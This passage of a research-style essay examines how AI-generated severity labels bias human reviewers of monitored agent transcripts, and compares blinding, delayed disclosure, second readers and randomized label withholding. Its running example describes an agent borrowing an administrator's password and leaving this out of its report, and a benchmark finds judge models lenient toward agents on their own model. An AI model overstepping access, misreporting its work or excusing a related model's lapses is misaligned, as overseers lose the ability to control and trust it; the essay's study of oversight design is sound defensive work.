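The students seem to have deferred to the agent, but the experiment can't show how much, because nobody labelled the same conversations without seeing the agent's assessment. Students might have given many of the same labels on their own. The rise in high and critical ratings may reflect worse failures rather than anchoring, since successful prompts rose by a similar factor. The best reason for concern is that the students seldom objected even though the agent flagged 275 turns and only 51 prompts counted as successful. The agent either raised many false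 alarms or used a looser standard than the one used to count successes.

The students had read the chatbot's replies before the agent's assessment appeared, so they could form their own opinion, though not record it. An overseer who sees a label first has less protection against its influence. But most of the students had never done this kind of work, they had 12 minutes, and nothing happened if they were wrong. Experienced reviewers with real responsibilities might disagree with the agent more often. The agent also mostly pushed the students towards calling something a failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how wrong "low" labels affect people.

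Park and colleagues' system shows practitioners both judgements when an auditor and the agent disagree. That is sensible, but the auditor and agent agreed on the type of failure 96% of the time, which left only 11 disagreements to show among the flagged turns.

### Where the comparison with emergency medicine breaks down

The California researchers could estimate how many critically ill patients the nurses missed because the hospitals recorded what happened to those patients afterwards. Some patients leave and fall ill elsewhere, but somebody will usually notice an undertriaged patient with a torn aorta, while a mislabelled transcript may never be noticed. If the overnight agent's use of the administrator's password causes no visible damage, nobody learns that the "low" label was wrong, and the task stays in the company's records as routine. The Tumbler Ridge messages became known because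 a public attack led police to a suspect whose account OpenAI could identify.

To measure undertriage, an AI company therefore has to look for missed cases itself instead of waiting for bad outcomes. It can, for instance, audit the signals that the model rated low severity, but this turns up very few missed cases when severe signals are rare.

Another difference from medical triage is that the same model may both behave badly and label that behaviour, whereas an illness and a triage nurse have no common origin. An agent that borrows a password because it does not classify this as wrong may be labelled by a copy of itself that makes the same error.

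*CoworkerBench* provides evidence of such shared blind spots. Five models read 446 transcripts of agents' working days and judged whether each agent had handled the day well. Some of the agents ran on the same model as the judge. The judges had no list of checks and didn't know which model each agent ran on. They objected to between 22% and 69% of the runs that had failed at least one check. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, three of the five caught far fewer failures by agents running on their own model than the other judges did. The shortfall was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's Astra 6.2, 25 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 24 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic's two models showed no clear effect.

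The judges' explanations often mentioned the problem. In 38% of the failed checks the judges did not flag, the explanation described what the agent had done and called it acceptable, and in another 15% it identified the lapse but excused it. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with the asthma patient when it correctly interpreted a warning sign but still recommended waiting. More information would not have helped in these cases, because the judge had the relevant fact and gave it too little weight.

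Written checks seem to help a lot. In a separate comparison, Astra 6.2 and the benchmark's main judge, a DeepSeek model, graded the same 60 runs against the list of checks. They gave the same verdict on whole runs 98.9% of the time, and the DeepSeek judge showed no detectable leniency towards its own model. The checks may not fully explain these results, because the comparison used different runs and the judges graded what the agent had left behind instead of reading its transcript. The checks also work only for dangers that somebody thought to list. Because the benchmark's definition of failure depends on a model's application of those checks, the comparison would not reveal a mistake that both judges share.

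A monitored AI system may also influence its own label through what it writes or leaves out.

AI oversight is easier to study than hospital triage in one way, because a company can put a wrong severity label on a copy of an old transcript and see whether the reviewer notices, without harming anybody. A hospital can't deliberately give a sick person the wrong triage level to test a physician.

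## Designs that hide or delay the label

If a wrong "low" label makes reviewers miss severe transcripts, a company can withhold the label throughout the review (full blinding) or reveal it only after the reviewer has recorded an independent judgement (delayed disclosure). It can also replace the severity level with the evidence the model found, such as the step where the agent logs in with the administrator's password. It can let labels move a transcript up the queue but never down. Or it can keep the labels and add a second reviewer who has seen neither the label nor the first reviewer's conclusion.

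| Design | Corrects filtering? | Corrects ordering? | Corrects framing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blinding | No | Only if the company also shuffles the queue | Yes, if nothing else gives the label away |
| Delayed disclosure | No | No | For the first judgement, but not for later changes |
| Evidence without a level | No | No | Partly, because the choice of evidence also frames the case |
| Labels that only raise priority | Only if reviewers still read everything else | Partly | No |
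| Blind second reviewer | Only if the second reviewer also reads from the low pile | No | For the second reviewer |

Hiding the label doesn't help reviewers catch severe signals they never open, such as the two in the low pile in the example of 100,000 monthly signals. Reviewers who read only flagged signals also know that the model flagged each one, even if the screen doesn't show the flag. To keep them from knowing, the company would have to mix in signals from the low pile, which take time to read and are almost never severe.

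Hiding the order can also delay the review of dangerous transcripts. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each transcript reads 96 in an eight-hour day. If the most dangerous one is at a random position, it waits about four hours on average, whereas a well-sorted queue would put it first. One compromise is to sort transcripts by severity into a few large batches and shuffle each batch, which limits the delay and makes it harder to guess a transcript's label from its position.

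### Raise-only labels and evidence without a level

Under a raise-only rule, each transcript gets a place in the queue that doesn't depend on the model, such as its order of arrival, and the model can only move it forward. The FDA's category of triage software for medical scans works in a similar way. The rule stops the model from demoting a transcript, but other transcripts can still overtake it. If the model moves 40 to the front, the transcripts behind them wait up to 200 minutes longer unless the company adds staff or sets a maximum wait. If reviewers have time only for the transcripts the model raised, the label still filters what they read.

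None of the experiments described here tested such a rule. The nearest evidence is Patterson and Kunar's finding that students missed more cancers when unflagged mammograms carried an explicit negative message than when they carried no message. This favours never displaying "low". But the students also needed more evidence to report a cancer on an unflagged image, so reviewers would probably still read something into the AI not raising the severity.

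Research on face matching gives some indirect support for removing the severity level altogether. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned similarity score. They thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the perpetrator. In another task, the researchers randomly assigned background information to the faces instead, and participants thought the people described as having committed similar crimes looked more like the perpetrator.

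The second result matters for designs that show evidence without a severity level, because the choice of facts also frames a case. The same transcript looks suspicious if the model points a reviewer to the login with the administrator's password, but routine if it points to the completed database updates. A transcript with no pointers may look safest. A company could reduce this last problem by having the model pick out the same number of unusual steps, say five, in every transcript.

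The pointers should also be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can open step 212 in seconds, but checking a claim that the agent's access was routine takes longer because the reviewer has to find out what the agent was allowed to do.

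### Experiments on judging first

Delayed disclosure is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in fields such as medicine and aviation.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the effect of hiding or delaying an AI's suggestions. They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others were given one of three forcing designs and had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often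 participants picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing lowered the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People in the forcing designs still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. They also seem to have followed less of the correct advice, which is why the overall scores were almost the same. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting.

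In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of having people judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain witness statements from three criminal cases and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had.

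The advantage mostly disappeared at the next step. The people who had judged first now saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, who also had the assessment in front of them. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.256). A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31% of those who judged first correctly answered all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

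Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. Of the 74 who judged first in the first experiment, 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A reviewer who thinks a transcript is severe, sees "low" and settles on "moderate" makes the same compromise, which may keep the transcript from reaching the head of security.

In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's. Nearly all of this gap came from findings that didn't need urgent care. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

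The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. On the findings where experts tend to agree, judging first helped when the AI was wrong (66% correct, against 62% for those who saw its results immediately) and hurt when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so seeing its results immediately gave slightly better accuracy overall (91% against 90%), though a study of 19 people can't establish such a small difference.

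The interface may partly explain the contrast between these experiments. Agudo and colleagues made the AI's assessment the default, which people had to confirm or modify. Fogliato and colleagues kept radiologists' own diagnoses in place unless they changed them. Expertise probably mattered too, but a company that wants to preserve people's first judgements should keep them as the default.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates first, then gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

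By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who reads the login and then sees "low" should reach the same 25% as one who sees "low" first. If the two orders give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Delaying the label can therefore replace anchoring on it with reluctance to revise one's own first answer.

The more dependable benefit of delaying the label is the record of what the reviewer thought before seeing it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should examine disagreements between the person and the AI. In their first experiment, this rule would have triggered a second review of the third case for all 49 people who first judged it correctly, including those who later switched to the AI's wrong answer. A safety team could do the same with any transcript that a reviewer first called severe, even if the reviewer changed the rating after seeing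 a "low" label.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

A company could also have the model give a label only some of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing an AI's response. One group always received advice. The other group was told that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, and on two randomly chosen decisions the AI displayed "No advice available".

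Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 53.3% switched to the AI's choice if it had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it never had. Among everyone else, the share was 68.1% if it had sometimes withheld advice and 73.4% if it never had, a difference that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that occasionally getting no advice gives them a rest.

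All of the AI's advice was sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether confident people would also accept more bad advice. The comparison was also slightly unfair to constant advice. On the two decisions where one group saw no advice, the AI recommended an alternative to the other group, even to people who had already chosen an equally good option, which could irritate anyone who knew the subject.

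What reviewers are told about missing labels matters as much as the missing labels themselves. People who believe that the AI provides a label only when it can help may take a missing label to mean that they don't need help. If a company withholds labels at random, it should tell reviewers, or they will look for a reason why a label is missing.

### Sequential unmasking and blind second readers

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they know whom the police suspect. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes linear sequential unmasking, in which a fingerprint examiner analyses and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may start finding its features in a smudge. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that this procedure restricts which conclusions examiners may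 change afterwards and requires them to document any changes.

Dror argues that fingerprint examiners should never see a suspect's criminal record because it is irrelevant to whether two prints match, although they receive it in over 40% of cases. They need the suspect's print to make the comparison, so they should see it, but late in the process. A severity label is relevant if the model sorts by severity better than chance, so this reasoning supports delaying the label more than hiding it entirely.

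An expanded version of the procedure sets the order in which experts examine all the evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A reviewer of the overnight transcript would begin with the agent's recorded steps, then check which accounts it had permission to use. The reviewer would read the model's label near the end, along with the agent's morning report, which left out the password. The logic is persuasive, but Dror's paper reports no trial comparing examiners' error rates with and without the procedure.

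Second opinions can be influenced in the same way. In April 2024, a court in Oregon barred prosecutors from telling a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them. Dror also warns that courts can count the same evidence twice when one witness has influenced another. In the Bayes' rule example, the reviewer's estimate of 25% already reflects the "low" label. If a manager sees both the estimate and the label and lowers the odds by another factor of three, the probability falls to about 10% without any new evidence.

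A second reader who does not see the label cannot be misled by it. Suppose reviewers notice the problem in 80% of severe transcripts without a label and in 50% of those wrongly labelled "low". If both readers see the label and their misses are independent, at least one notices the problem in 75% of the mislabelled transcripts. If only the first reader sees the label, the figure is 90%. Real gains would be smaller because some transcripts are hard for everyone. The company also has to pay for two readings of every transcript.

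Breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the researchers deliberately showed second readers the first reader's marks in every case. For half the cases, they hid only whether a person or an AI had made the marks, which is a much weaker form of concealment than hiding the marks themselves.

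A second model costs less than a second person, but its agreement can mislead reviewers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, with advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further improvement. They relied too much on the models when all of them agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform. If two models label a transcript "low" because both missed the same problem, showing both labels could make the reviewer less careful than showing one.

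### Slower reviews, lost advice and dangerous delays

Judging first did not measurably slow the veterinary radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied too much for a firm conclusion. But those who judged first felt slower, rating the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Reviewers who consider the first judgment pointless may start entering a quick answer just to reveal the label, which would defeat the purpose of the design.

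Hiding labels also removes a useful prompt for caution. When the radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw its results from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, while those who made their own judgment first wanted one in 9%. This difference is uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they may take a disagreement with the AI more seriously when they see it early than when they have already finished the work.

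Discarding a good model's advice is a real loss. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. An AI that is usually right gives people more correct advice to reject, so that ratio is less damning than it seems. More troubling, the interfaces in the experiment changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad, which in signal detection theory is closer to a change in threshold than in discrimination. If hiding a label works the same way, it will prevent some errors and cause others.

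Delaying the label is dangerous when harm continues while the reviewer reads. A dispatcher taking a call about a cardiac arrest shouldn't have to record a judgement before seeing an alert. An agent also shouldn't keep an administrator's password while a reviewer works through four hundred steps. In such cases the company can separate containment from judgement. A "high" label could automatically suspend the agent's access, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the label could then decide what the agent had done.

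Automatic containment suits steps that are easy to reverse. Suspending an agent that runs a hospital's medication orders could do more harm than waiting ten minutes for a person to review the case. If the agent has finished its work and no longer has access to anything, a short delay would do little harm, so the company has time to collect an independent judgement first.

### Measuring the effect by withholding labels at random

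An organisation can measure how severity labels affect its reviewers' conclusions by hiding the label on a random selection of signals and comparing the results. The model still labels every signal in the background, so the organisation knows what each reviewer would have seen. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes this arrangement as silent deployment. Signals with visible and hidden labels should appear at similar points in the queue, or the comparison will mix the effect of the label with the effect of queue order. If a reviewer dismisses a real signal whose hidden label was "high", the system can record that answer, then reveal the label and prompt the reviewer to look again.

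The difficulty is finding enough severe cases. Suppose labels lower the share of severe transcripts that reviewers catch from 84% to 69%, as in the earlier threshold example. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of severe cases needed in each arm is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ (0.84 − 0.69)² ≈ 120

About 18 severe signals surface each month, so collecting 240 would take more than a year, and the company would still have to work out which signals were severe. It therefore has to plant known cases, such as old transcripts that experts have already assessed, with the names and dates changed. Each planted case should appear with a label for some reviewers and without one for others. Showing 30 cases to eight reviewers each would give 240 decisions, but these would be weaker evidence about severe cases in general than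 decisions about 240 different transcripts.

Planting severe cases also makes them more common among the signals reviewers see, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Adding all 240 to a single month's 2,018 flagged signals would raise the severe share from 0.9% to about 11%, while adding 20 a month for a year would raise it only to about 1.9%. The company should also plant about 200 harmless transcripts per arm, which is enough to detect a fall in the false alarm rate from 16% to 7%. Without counting false alarms, it can't tell whether reviewers who miss more severe cases are applying a higher threshold for escalation or are worse at telling severe cases from harmless ones.

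A test that puts "low" on every planted severe case measures the harm of wrong labels, not the value of the labelling system. Suppose a wrong "low" lowers the catch rate by 15 percentage points and a correct "high" raises it by 5. If reviewers read everything and the model gives "high" to 90% of severe transcripts and "low" to the rest, labels raise the catch rate by 3 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15). A company that tested only wrong labels would see the 15-point drop and remove a system that was helping.

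### Why a fixed test period can mislead

Reviewers' reliance on a label can change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a defendant's risk score only if the case number was even. The usual analysis assumes that each decision is independent of the others. But a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores, because half the cases don't have one.

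Raji and Liu model three ways reliance on a tool could change. People may follow it more as they see it more often, follow it less when it produces more high-risk labels than they can handle, or follow it less after seeing it make mistakes. In a simple version of the first model, a judge ignores the tool's scores until they appear in more than a certain share of cases, and then always follows them. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half the cases will find no effect, even though the judge would defer to the tool in every disagreement once it was in full use.

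Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a single comparison mixes together. Invented catch rates for severe transcripts with a wrong "low" label show how:

| Reviewer's experience | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Has never seen labels | 84% |
| Sees a label for the first time | 80% |
| Has seen labels for six months | 69% |
| Loses the label after six months with it | 76% |

Introducing labels has a global effect of a 15-point loss, made up of an immediate effect of 4 points and a habituation effect of 11. The skilling effect is the 8-point loss that remains when the label is removed, and it may occur because reviewers have got out of the habit of looking for themselves. A trial in the first week would find only the 4-point loss. A trial that randomly withheld labels from experienced reviewers would find 76% without labels and 69% with them, a loss of 7 points, which is less than half the global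 effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose having some reviewers always see the tool and others never see it, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Comparing the groups shows the effect of each arrangement. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed accounted for changes in behaviour. A safety team with ten reviewers would struggle to use the full design, because one unusually careful person could create or hide a difference between groups. The team could still withhold a small share of labels indefinitely and compare quiet weeks with busy ones, which a single test month wouldn't allow.

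### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for emergency patient triage. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

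Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's current consolidated text gives the up-to-date deadlines.

Warning people about a bias can reduce it, but awareness alone leaves much of the problem in place. Dror argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower and that trying to suppress it can strengthen it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On the images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 4% of the time working alone, 35% with the AI's advice, and 32% with the advice and a warning about its errors. The warning seems to have helped more in a second phase,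 when the corresponding error rates were 6%, 24% and 15%. Kunar and Watson also found that a strong warning reduced over-reliance.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider that builds the system has to enable awareness of automation bias, but over-reliance happens at the organisation that uses it, which decides how many cases a reviewer handles and whether the label appears first. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint competent overseers but not to make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both parties accountable.

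The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. It also notes that some operators hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Hiding the label would make it easier for such a reviewer to form an independent first judgement, but managers would still have to back the reviewer who escalates a transcript that the model labelled "low".

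Enforcement is difficult because a regulator trying to prove automation bias needs to know what the overseer would have decided without the label. Randomly withholding labels can show this for a group of decisions, and a company could give the results to a regulator as evidence that its oversight works. The results can't show whether a label misled a particular reviewer about a particular transcript.
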